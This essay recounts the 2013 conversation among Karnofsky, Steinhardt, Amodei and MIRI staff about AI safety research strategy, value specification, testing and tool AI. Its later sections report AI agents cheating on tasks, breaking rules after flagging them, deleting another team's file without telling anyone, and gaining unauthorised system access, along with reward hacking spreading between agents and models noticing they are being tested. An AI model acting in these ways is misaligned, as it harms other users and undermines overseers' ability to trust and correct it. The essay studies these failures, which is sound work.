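# The 2013 conversation in which Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei questioned MIRI's research strategy

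## The meeting and the research programme it questioned

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. On 27 October 2013, two of its staff met with three outsiders who doubted its strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. At the start of the transcript, which Open Philanthropy hosts, Karnofsky admits that the three often complained to each other about MIRI's "bad strategy". He also admits that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why, so he asked MIRI to speak first.

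Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow and the main theorist at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director. Karnofsky was co-CEO of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and had published a long critique of MIRI in 2012. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, where Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. All five belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

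Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, a leading AI company, and is its chief executive. Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Steinhardt became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Muehlhauser left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, where he worked on AI policy grants. Yudkowsky stayed at MIRI.

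MIRI transcribed much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased it for clarity, brevity and privacy, so quotations from the 62-page transcript may not be the speakers' exact words. Steinhardt drafted the summary of disagreements that MIRI published alongside it in January 2014. Yudkowsky thought the draft put several of his views badly and wrote his own versions. Steinhardt doubted that any wording would please them both, so he kept his original statements and pasted in Yudkowsky's mostly unchanged. Muehlhauser then passed the document round until everybody was content, and a couple of points were left out because the participants could not agree on how to phrase them. Because of this process, paired statements in the summary sometimes address different points, and the transcript is the better guide to who was answering what.

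MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* reports a conversation on 16 January 2014 in which Karnofsky said he and Yudkowsky still did not "see eye to eye on AI". It also lists three earlier recorded conversations, including the 2013 one discussed here.

### What MIRI was trying to build

The speakers all had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. No such machine existed in 2013, and they mostly reasoned about it using terms from decision theory. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a score, and an agent with a utility function picks whichever action it expects to score best. The score need not reflect anything people care about. The stock example, which comes up throughout the transcript, is an AI whose score is the number of paperclips in existence, and which turns everything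 within reach into paperclips.

*Self-modification* means an AI rewriting its own code or building a successor. Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to do this a great deal, and he worried that a single mistaken change could distort the goals of every later version. In a strategy statement that spring, MIRI (2013) therefore defined *Friendly AI* as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". Someone has to choose good goals, but much of the difficulty is in the "stably" part, making sure those goals survive all the rewriting.

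Yudkowsky's proposed goal for an AI was *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Nobody at MIRI was working on it directly, and Yudkowsky told the meeting that he had more or less set it aside because it was too difficult for the time being.

### The turn to mathematics

Until 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, did research, taught clear thinking, and ran an annual conference. It gave up the teaching and the conference. After planning sessions from January to March 2013 and advice from more than twenty outsiders, it also decided to do less public outreach and to shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

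MIRI argued against outreach because it was not sure that more publicity would do much good, and because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige it could not match. Mathematics also competed for its researchers' time with what MIRI called strategic research, the study of how AI might develop and what people could usefully do about it. MIRI thought good strategic research was valuable but hard to buy. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because hardly anybody had written the existing analysis down clearly. MIRI saw a comparative advantage in mathematics, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side of Friendly AI.

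MIRI also argued that mathematical work could gain academic traction more easily than work on AI strategy. Readers of a strategy paper have to accept a string of disputed premises, whereas a mathematician can take up a cleanly stated problem without caring whether it matters to the world. MIRI's favourite piece of evidence was that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft of its first result within hours. Muehlhauser told donors the same story in *Greetings from The Executive Director*. It shows that MIRI could get the attention of first-rate mathematicians, but from the start of the meeting Steinhardt did not think it obvious that mathematicians had the best skills for making AI safe.

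MIRI divided its open questions into math problems, which could be stated precisely, and philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which could not yet be. MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into math problems over time, as Claude Shannon did in 1948 when he defined the vague idea of information. Small workshops, costing about $5,000 each, would test how quickly this could happen.

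At the October meeting, the two men from MIRI gave rather different reasons for choosing this course. Yudkowsky said bluntly that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, that he did not expect this to change, and that the mission was therefore to "just go do it". He had never had much hope that MIRI could approach an AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its machine safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning. MIRI was gathering people to do research, he said, with no special aim of influencing others.

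Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make technical progress, but he was less sure than Yudkowsky how AI would go, and his reasons were more varied. He expected to learn some strategic facts only by trying to design the systems, such as how many possible designs are close to a Friendly AI but would be disastrous. He thought hard technical problems attracted more capable people, whom he could then get to think about strategy too, and he was starting a reading group on the draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for that purpose. Other organisations had also taken over much of MIRI's older work in community-building and strategy by then.

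The two accounts imply different standards for judging the programme. On Muehlhauser's account, a theorem that proved useless for AI could still have been worthwhile if it brought good people in. Yudkowsky's account is stricter, because the research must eventually contribute to a machine that works.

### The Löbian obstacle

The best-developed problem on MIRI's list came from asking how an AI could trust a version of itself that it had not yet built. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the June 2013 post that announced a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, explains why MIRI wanted something like mathematical proof here. If each self-modification carries an independent chance of disaster, the total risk grows with every change. If a test leaves a one-in-a-thousand risk per change, for example, the AI has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand changes without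 disaster (0.999^1000). Proofs avoid this accumulation because, if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as reliable as the first.

So imagine an AI that relies on proofs, and call the formal theory in which it reasons T: a set of axioms, with rules for deriving sentences from them. If T includes enough arithmetic, it can encode its own proofs as numbers, and "there is a proof of φ in T" becomes a sentence of T. Write that sentence Provable(φ). One would like T to prove, for every φ, that Provable(φ) → φ, or in English that whatever T proves is so. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this is available:

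> If T proves "Provable(φ) → φ", then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

The derivation uses three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents (2024)* lists under their usual names. By *necessitation*, if T proves φ, it also proves Provable(φ). By *axiom K*, T proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. By *axiom 4*, T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. Now assume that T proves Provable(φ) → φ.

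1. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves yields a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "Provable(ψ) → φ".
2. Necessitation and axiom K, applied to that equivalence, give: if ψ is provable, then if Provable(ψ) is itself provable, so is φ.
3. Axiom 4 supplies the inner condition, which leaves Provable(ψ) → Provable(φ).
4. By the assumption, Provable(φ) → φ. So T proves Provable(ψ) → φ.
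5. But step 4 is just what ψ states, so T proves ψ. By necessitation T proves Provable(ψ), and with step 4 it proves φ.

Suppose the AI has a goal G and takes an action *b* only after finding a proof in T that *b* leads to G. It is considering whether to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and so will come up with actions the first AI never thought of. To approve the successor, the first AI has to prove that those actions will lead to G. It knows that the successor will do *b* only if "*b* leads to G" is provable in T. To conclude that *b* does lead to G, it has to be able to infer φ from Provable(φ) in general, because it cannot list the successor's actions in advance. Löb's theorem rules out that general inference for any consistent T. The first AI could instead check each action separately, but then it would be doing all of the successor's thinking, and there would be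 little point in building one.

A strong theory can often prove that a weaker theory is sound, so an AI that reasons in T can approve a successor that reasons in something weaker. That successor would need a still weaker theory for its own successor, and so on, so an AI that was supposed to improve with each rewrite would lose logical strength each time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* explains the problem in terms of consistency. A successor with an inconsistent theory could "prove" that any action achieves the goal, so its builder has to rule inconsistency out, and can do so only if the successor's theory proves strictly less than the builder's.

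An agent that rewrites its own code does not avoid this problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness (2013)* observes that such an agent cannot even affirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine might mean putting some of its code off limits. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents, each provably justified in switching on the next, with reasoning power never falling below a set level. They did not regard the problem as solved. Their constructions used pure logic, and they had no satisfactory version for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real-world agent must.

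### A way round, up to a point

The programme's most admired result also came from its work on probability. It began at MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as authors. Christiano was still developing it in October 2013; MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records a talk he gave on it at Harvard twelve days before the meeting.

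The paper starts from a result related to Löb's theorem. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form the liar's sentence, "this sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors replaced true and false with probabilities. They wanted a function P that gives each sentence a probability, in a language with a symbol for P, so that sentences can describe their own probabilities and those of other sentences.

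*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why P cannot have perfect self-knowledge. Suppose that P(φ) lies between *a* and *b* exactly when P assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) is below 1, then P assigns probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is below 1, so P(G) is below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

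The repair is to keep only one direction of the requirement:

> If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

Suppose H is the sentence "the probability of H is less than 0.3". If P(H) were above 0.3, P would be certain of that, so H would be certainly false and P(H) would be 0. If P(H) were below 0.3, H would be certainly true and P(H) would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so P(H) must be exactly 0.3. The one-way rule then makes P certain that the value lies within any given interval around 0.3, however narrow, but never certain that it is exactly 0.3. This uncertainty prevents the paradox. A fixed-point theorem from topology is used to show that some P obeys the rule for every sentence at once, though the proof gives no method for computing it.

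The logic can be accurate about itself case by case, but it still did not provide the general self-trust that an AI would need when deciding whether to trust its successor. A P that obeys the rule cannot be certain of the general statement that it obeys the rule, because that would lead to a contradiction. A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves the stronger result that such a P cannot give any positive probability to its own coherence combined with a version of the rule stated inside the language.

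### What the obstacle was for

Yudkowsky did not think any of this meant that a real AI would ever run into Löb's theorem. He said so at the meeting and was baffled to find that he had been saying it for some time without being understood. Steinhardt had suggested that the obstacle was valuable as a difficulty any solution would probably have to face. "But that's totally not what the Lobian obstacle is," Yudkowsky replied. He valued it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. He thought a future theory of AI might avoid it, or somebody might find a simple solution. In the meantime, it gave people a place to start on self-reference in AI, and he found it extremely hard to isolate anything else that others could work on.

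Steinhardt had heard "not a big obstacle" several times and taken it to mean a small obstacle. He later had a note added to the transcript saying that his remarks on the subject were attempts to understand Yudkowsky, not statements of his own view.

Yudkowsky's claim that others could work on the problem has held up reasonably well. *Paradoxes of rational agency* appeared within six months of the June draft. Eleven years on, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle once they allow self-referring sentences, and presents two that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had left open. They also credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason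 probabilistically. That fits Yudkowsky's warning that the obstacle might never come up. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained on data, and they do not choose their actions by searching for proofs.

But an easily stated problem can keep people busy without getting them any closer to a safe machine. One commenter on the June post argued that a self-improving AI could be modelled in countless ways, such as a chess program that adjusts its own heuristics or the Chinese economy, and asked why results about agents that prove theorems should carry over to whatever people actually build. Someone replied in the paper's defence that an equally precise paper about self-replicating economies would be welcome too, since any formal model at least lets people say exactly what it fails to cover. That is a fair reason to have a formal model, but it doesn't show that this one was a good bet.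 Yudkowsky himself told the meeting that the obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant, and that it would be "kind of sad but still plausible" if the work on it taught nothing about how machines can reason about themselves. MIRI later set the programme aside.

Karnofsky spent much of the day trying to keep the discussion on decisions that MIRI could make. Early on he asked whether MIRI should plan to build its own Friendly AI or publish work for others to use, whether its technical problems were likely to be valuable either way, and whether it was courting the right people. By the afternoon he had recast these as his "big three" questions, which were whether friendliness needs to be built in from the ground up, whether it is worth trying to engage academia, and whether MIRI's research agenda is a good one. He pointed out that the group had not yet discussed the last question.

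## The smiling-faces AI and whether testing can make an AI safe

The first of the big three questions went back to the opening minutes, when Steinhardt said he was less convinced than MIRI that builders must design safety in from the ground up. Muehlhauser had already made MIRI's case, guessing that the quickest route to AGI is "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (MIRI, 2014 transcript). He said that people who write autopilot software choose a very different architecture because they want guarantees about what the software will do. He thought a safe AGI would need at least as much care.

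Steinhardt saw a tradeoff between technical research and outreach. The more technical research people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone has to persuade the builders before they begin.

Amodei asked whether MIRI could use a vision module in a Friendly AI if nobody could say exactly what happened inside it. He imagined Google using statistical learning to build such a module within ten or twenty years, about as good as the human visual cortex. He had thought MIRI was claiming that safety mattered down to the lowest level of processing. But Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy with sticking that onto a Friendly AI", though he wasn't sure it would help much.

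Yudkowsky distinguished parts that form beliefs from parts that choose actions. He didn't care how a component found proofs, for example, as long as it couldn't break out and damage the rest of the system. He was more nervous about a process that mutates policies (rules for choosing actions), runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times. If such a policy also controlled how the AI rewrote itself, he thought getting anything useful out of it safely might take another 50 years of research. He had few worries about the learning algorithms of 2013 running on the computers of the time, but he was much more worried about running them on a computer the size of the moon.

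Today's leading systems do not separate beliefs from policy. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, which is a matter of belief. Then they train the same network with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. One set of learned numbers therefore holds both, and the second stage looks a lot like the process that worried Yudkowsky. Companies have mostly ended up at the late end of Steinhardt's scale, adding safety training to networks designed for capability, and they rely heavily on testing to find out whether that training worked.

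### What a thousand trials can tell you

Steinhardt thought that a policy chosen so blindly would not work. "I want to believe that, but the problem is that human brains work," Yudkowsky replied. He argued that brains are also just what worked the last million times, and that they go wrong when you move them from their ancestral environment to one with high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that people "don't go that haywire".

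Yudkowsky said the underlying difficulty was *context changes*, shifts in an AI's power or surroundings that make its past behaviour a poor guide. He accepted statistics where its assumptions hold. After 1,000 draws from a well-mixed barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. That agrees with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from complete ignorance about the barrel and puts the chance at 1/(n + 2) after n successes, in this case 1 in 1,002. A more cautious statistician would point out that a barrel with a 0.3% failure rate still gives 1,000 draws without a failure about 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that the next draw comes from the same barrel.

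It is possible to say how much a change of barrel matters. Suppose that no situation is more than *k* times as likely in real use as it was in testing. Then:

> failure rate in use ≤ *k* × failure rate in testing

If *k* is 10, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 during testing can rise to at most 1 in 1,000 in real use. But there is no such *k* if real use includes situations that never came up in testing, as it would if the AI was tested only while it was weak and later became strong. The tests then put no limit on the failure rate.

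Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine testing, proofs and backup hardware. Steinhardt disliked the comparison, because a rover's designers know how restricted its surroundings will be. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Amodei asked whether the extra complexity of AGI should make people try harder for formal proofs or rely more on statistics. Steinhardt favoured statistics. Yudkowsky wanted a mixture, in which the AI reasons about the world with probabilities and something like proof protects the process by which it rewrites itself. He said he would gladly accept a 99.999% statistical guarantee for a whole AI, but he didn't believe testing could provide even a 90% one.

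In MIRI's summary, Steinhardt also says that logical approaches are unlikely to scale to human-level AI. He has been right so far, since the systems that scaled were statistical. But Yudkowsky's point about the barrel applies to any system that people judge by its past behaviour, including statistical ones.

### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. It does so 10,000 times, and its programmers conclude that it produces happiness. Then it becomes powerful enough to make smiles directly, so it covers everything with little smiling faces and no longer makes anyone happy.

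Steinhardt said the smiling-faces AI seemed to him "extraordinarily dysfunctional," and Amodei thought it had a very brittle model of the world. They argued that an AI that couldn't tell happiness from a smiley face would have failed long before it was powerful enough to be dangerous.

"It totally understood the difference," Yudkowsky replied. "You, the programmer, misunderstood what it was doing." The AI achieved its goal both before and after the change. Amodei still found the design strange. The AI would need a detailed model of what makes people smile, and he didn't see why anyone would combine that with such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had chosen the goal knowingly, because the programmers had watched the AI's behaviour but could not look inside it to see what was producing that behaviour.

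Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about brittleness, because an AI needs an excellent model of the world to get smiles in the easiest way.

A smile-seeking AI would probably reveal its flaw early, such as by preferring a photographer's forced grins to quiet contentment. Steinhardt came close to saying this when he objected that the world changes all the time, and that a system that can't cope with small changes won't last long enough to face a big one. Yudkowsky's scenario works only if easy ways to produce smiles appear suddenly. He expected a sudden jump once an AI began improving itself, and said he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters were going to grow gradually enough for people to "plot on neat charts".

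Amodei also suggested that safety and competence might go together, so that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would make some crippling mistake first. Yudkowsky thought that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but that it can work without being safe.

### Why reality corrects beliefs and not values

Steinhardt asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs if an AI can learn both. Yudkowsky's test was whether reality would "bite back" against an error. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the mistake. If something corrupts a tenth of its utility function, the other nine tenths won't correct it, because no observation will contradict the new values. Learning more about the world makes a paperclip maximiser better at making paperclips but doesn't change its goal.

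One remedy is a *meta-utility function*, a rule that tells the AI how to learn what its utility function should be, for instance from people. The AI would then use evidence to revise its values as well as its beliefs. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible, but said somebody would have to code it explicitly. He expected the coding to be 10% of the work, with the other 90% going into making sure the rule kept operating as the AI improved itself.

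Steinhardt thought companies would have good reasons to work on this long before AI surpassed humans. "Great! Who's working on it?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years," Yudkowsky said.

Steinhardt then remembered related work in which a program watches an expert drive and infers what the driver is trying to achieve. The programmers supply features such as smooth, bumpy and slippery road, and the program works out how much the driver cares about each. Yudkowsky was unimpressed because people had already classified the road. He would have been very impressed by a program that came up with "slippery" itself, or by one that had no prior information about video games but worked out from watching someone play *Super Mario Bros.* that the player wanted to survive. In the summary he adds that it would be extremely hard to write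 down parameters that included even people's selfish desires, unless the parameters could describe any computation.

His forecast proved wrong in under four years. In 2017 Amodei co-authored *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, whose first author was Paul Christiano, the mathematician behind MIRI's probabilistic logic. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to score clips so that, if two clips scored *s* and *t*, the chance of a person preferring the first was e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*t*). Reinforcement learning then trained the AI to get high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone having to list the features of a good backflip. Companies later used the same method to train chatbots, much as Steinhardt had predicted.

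But the method learns what people approve of, which may differ from what they want. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the human judges as if it was grasping. Yudkowsky had warned at the meeting that a learned category of what humans agree with would include "all the ways you fool humans".

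### Terri Schiavo and the crack addict

That warning came from an argument about *natural categories*, concepts that a learner forms because they help it predict the world, whatever it values. Yudkowsky's example of an unnatural category was "person", as applied to Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents fought in court for years over removing her feeding tube. An AI could know everything about her brain and predict her every movement without settling whether she was a person, so predicting the world accurately would never require it to draw the line where people would want it.

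Steinhardt replied that an AI would need such categories to predict what humans will do. Karnofsky asked whether there was no natural difference between what makes people say "Yay" and what a reasonable person would call flourishing. Amodei pointed out that a crack addict's brain is doing something very different from that of someone living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky agreed, and said an AI would model the difference in terms of things like dopamine and addiction. But he said it would have no reason to sort all human minds into fulfilled and unfulfilled ones. If it did have a category for feeling fulfilled, that category would also include people whose brains it had altered to make them feel good. Amodei thought an AI that dealt with people over a long time might need the longer-term concept of fulfillment. Yudkowsky asked why, and Steinhardt moved the discussion on.

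The published summary reduces this to a flat disagreement, in which Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei hold that Schiavo's personhood is a natural category and Yudkowsky holds that it isn't. Steinhardt's position in the transcript is subtler. He expected an AI to have concepts for all the things people care about, including their "actual desires", perhaps as one of a thousand concepts it used to predict people. But he said, "There just won't be any connection that ties that to actions." He also agreed that facts about the world alone cannot tell an AI what to value. Steinhardt thus conceded most of what Yudkowsky needed for the smiling-faces example.

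Language models have since shown that Steinhardt was right. They can discuss the Schiavo case and explain why an addict's cravings may not reflect what the addict wants. They learned to do so by predicting human writing, which is full of arguments about such things. Which concepts are natural for a learner depends partly on what it has to predict. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that studied people only to manipulate or remove them, and such an AI might not have needed these concepts.

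Amodei later made the other half of Steinhardt's claim himself. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that values were not guaranteed to emerge as models grew. He said a model learns to predict what comes next, and "its job is facts not values". He said "there aren't bits for" what it should value.

### Did MIRI expect values to be hard to specify?

In the same year Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, reopened the argument with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could give sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad, and that GPT-4's answers came close to providing one, which people could consult without first building a superintelligence. He stressed that he was not claiming MIRI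 had thought AIs wouldn't understand human values.

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. The 2013 transcript supports him well. In it, his smile-making AI "totally understood the difference", and he said explicitly that his worries about superintelligence did not come from it having an inaccurate model of the world. He also estimated that the meta-utility function was only a tenth of the work.

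Other parts of the conversation support Barnett's view. Yudkowsky said that superintelligences would be great at learning concepts unsupervised, but he said of moral concepts, "I don't think they have natural abilities to get right." He called this a very difficult, very deep problem. He also said that an AI would learn many categories without special effort, but not the kind at issue in the Schiavo case. Language models learned at least a rough version of those categories by predicting text, which took less work than he expected. Barnett therefore seems right that one part of the problem turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky thought in 2013, though Yudkowsky also seems right that he had never considered it the main part.

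How useful a rough version would be is less clear, because the barrel problem arises again, with the value function in place of the AI. GPT-4's moral judgements look good on the cases people think to ask about, but a much more powerful AI, searching for whatever outcome those judgements rate highest, might find strange cases where they are badly wrong.

In practice, AI models have known a rule and still broken it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke explicit rules or went outside their permitted scope in cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. This is close to what Steinhardt described, a concept too weakly connected to action.

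### Cheating and test awareness in 2026

There are now neat charts of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, though they plot small failures, not disasters. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which shows how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. Of the 20 models on the chart, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

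Steinhardt and Amodei had called this class of failure implausible, but capable commercial AIs have produced it, so an AI doesn't have to be dysfunctional to fail this way. However, the failures have appeared early enough for people to count them and train against them, which is closer to what Steinhardt and Amodei expected than to Yudkowsky's sudden jump. The tracker provides little evidence about context change itself, because a rate of 0.8% describes one model's behaviour in 25 scenarios at its present level of ability.

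*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing these agents one at a time would have given an accurate guarantee about how they behave alone, but a badly misleading one about how they behave in teams, even though the agents had not become more powerful.

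An AI may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, whereas the smiling-faces AI fooled its programmers without knowing that they were watching. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on audits in which investigators looked inside its Claude Mythos 5.2 model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts they connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the post that gives these figures, complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can say how far good test results carry over to ordinary use.

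A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

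None of this tests the change that worried Yudkowsky most, from an AI that people can control to one they can't. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, acknowledges this gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that a model's capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

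## The question-answering AI and whether hard problems can wait for better tools

An AI that only gave advice would seem to avoid the trouble with the smiling-faces AI, because a person would decide what to do with each answer. Karnofsky had been pressing this idea on MIRI's supporters since 2011. That year he argued about it for six weeks with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI's work, first on a call that Amodei joined and then by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Amodei already doubted MIRI's picture of AI safety as defusing a bomb, and thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI might not apply to whatever people eventually built.

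### A tool and an agent

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned this into a contrast between two kinds of program, a *tool* and an *agent*. They start with the same calculation and differ only in what they do with the result:

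A tool AI and an agent AI both start by working out, from the existing data, which action A would most increase some quantity P. The tool then shows the user A, its likely consequences, and other actions that scored well, while the agent carries out A.

Most software keeps the two steps separate, so Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out the instruction to act. The tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would not be programmed to maximize P. It would only work out what would maximize P and report the answer. He distinguished this tool from the *oracles* that MIRI's staff had discussed, which also only answered questions but which he understood to be agents locked in a box.

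Yudkowsky replied later that year that the "Google Maps AGI" contained four parts nobody knew how to build. It would have to understand what the user wanted, model the world well enough to predict the effects of an action, find good plans, and explain them. Planning is hard because no general planner can check every possible action. Researchers took about thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, and they needed new mathematics and a cluster of computers. An AI that beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

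The AI's explanation of its answer worried him too. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a tree of billions of positions. An AI would have to select what to tell the user. Formally, that might mean predicting how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs and choosing one on that basis.

Yudkowsky adapted a commenter's example in which a patient asks the AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI says that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

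This argument only works if the AI scores its answers by what happens after the user hears them. Google Maps scores a route by things like driving time, not by the effect of displaying it. Yudkowsky showed that "just display the plan" is not a specification, but he did not show that every way of specifying it leads to manipulation.

Amodei made a similar distinction at the 2013 meeting. He saw danger in an AI whose plans took account of how people would respond to what it told them. Yudkowsky answered that any powerful AI would naturally reason about people, and that manipulating them would help with most goals.

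Amodei also suggested letting the AI remember as little as possible between questions. Google Maps, for example, can work out a new route from wherever the driver is. Yudkowsky replied that designing a Boeing 747 is different because the wing has to fit the rest of the plane. He argued that if an AI could forget everything after designing the wing and still design a plane to match, it would also come up with the same manipulation again.

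### Can an AI answer questions without having goals?

In MIRI's transcript, Steinhardt then described a simpler machine that would understand English, translate a question into a precise logical form with probabilities, and work out the answer from a large database. He said Amodei found such a machine plausible, whereas Yudkowsky thought that anything that understood English as people do would have to reason in ways that gave it goals.

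Yudkowsky said a goal-free oracle might be possible but would take 50 years longer to build than Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build powerful AI together, and he argued that an AI without goals couldn't help design itself, so the programmers would have to do everything. "If the AI doesn't have goals, how does it have design goals?" he asked. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that programmers already had useful software assistants, such as compilers and proof assistants.

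Amodei was surprised that Yudkowsky's objection to a goal-free oracle was mainly about time. Yudkowsky thought people could do almost anything in 200 years, even build a superintelligence that didn't believe there was a number between 16 and 18.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, nine years after the meeting. It answered questions in fluent English, and nobody had built a Friendly AI first. Yudkowsky had the order wrong for AIs of that level, though he had been talking about much more powerful ones. Steinhardt's database didn't come about either. Language models instead produce their answers from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly.

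Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, argued in 2023 that Amodei's side of this exchange looked bad in hindsight. In his reading, Amodei had expected neural networks to have no particular goals, or easily controlled ones, and to answer questions by looking things up and reasoning transparently. Gwern found it ironic that Amodei later founded Anthropic. Someone objected that language models had turned out more like oracles than people expected, and Gwern replied that they were much more like humans.

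Gwern was right about how language models work but a little unfair to Amodei. The database was Steinhardt's example, and Amodei told the meeting that he found it hard to imagine a system that didn't consider alternatives and score them. He suggested that this could happen inside a machine whose top-level goal was only to print an answer.

Tallinn came closest to predicting what happened next. In 2011 he warned that anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query it for the best next step towards some goal and carry out that step. His example was a program that asked what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it as a master, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He later agreed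 that adding such a program to a Google Maps AGI would probably be trivial.

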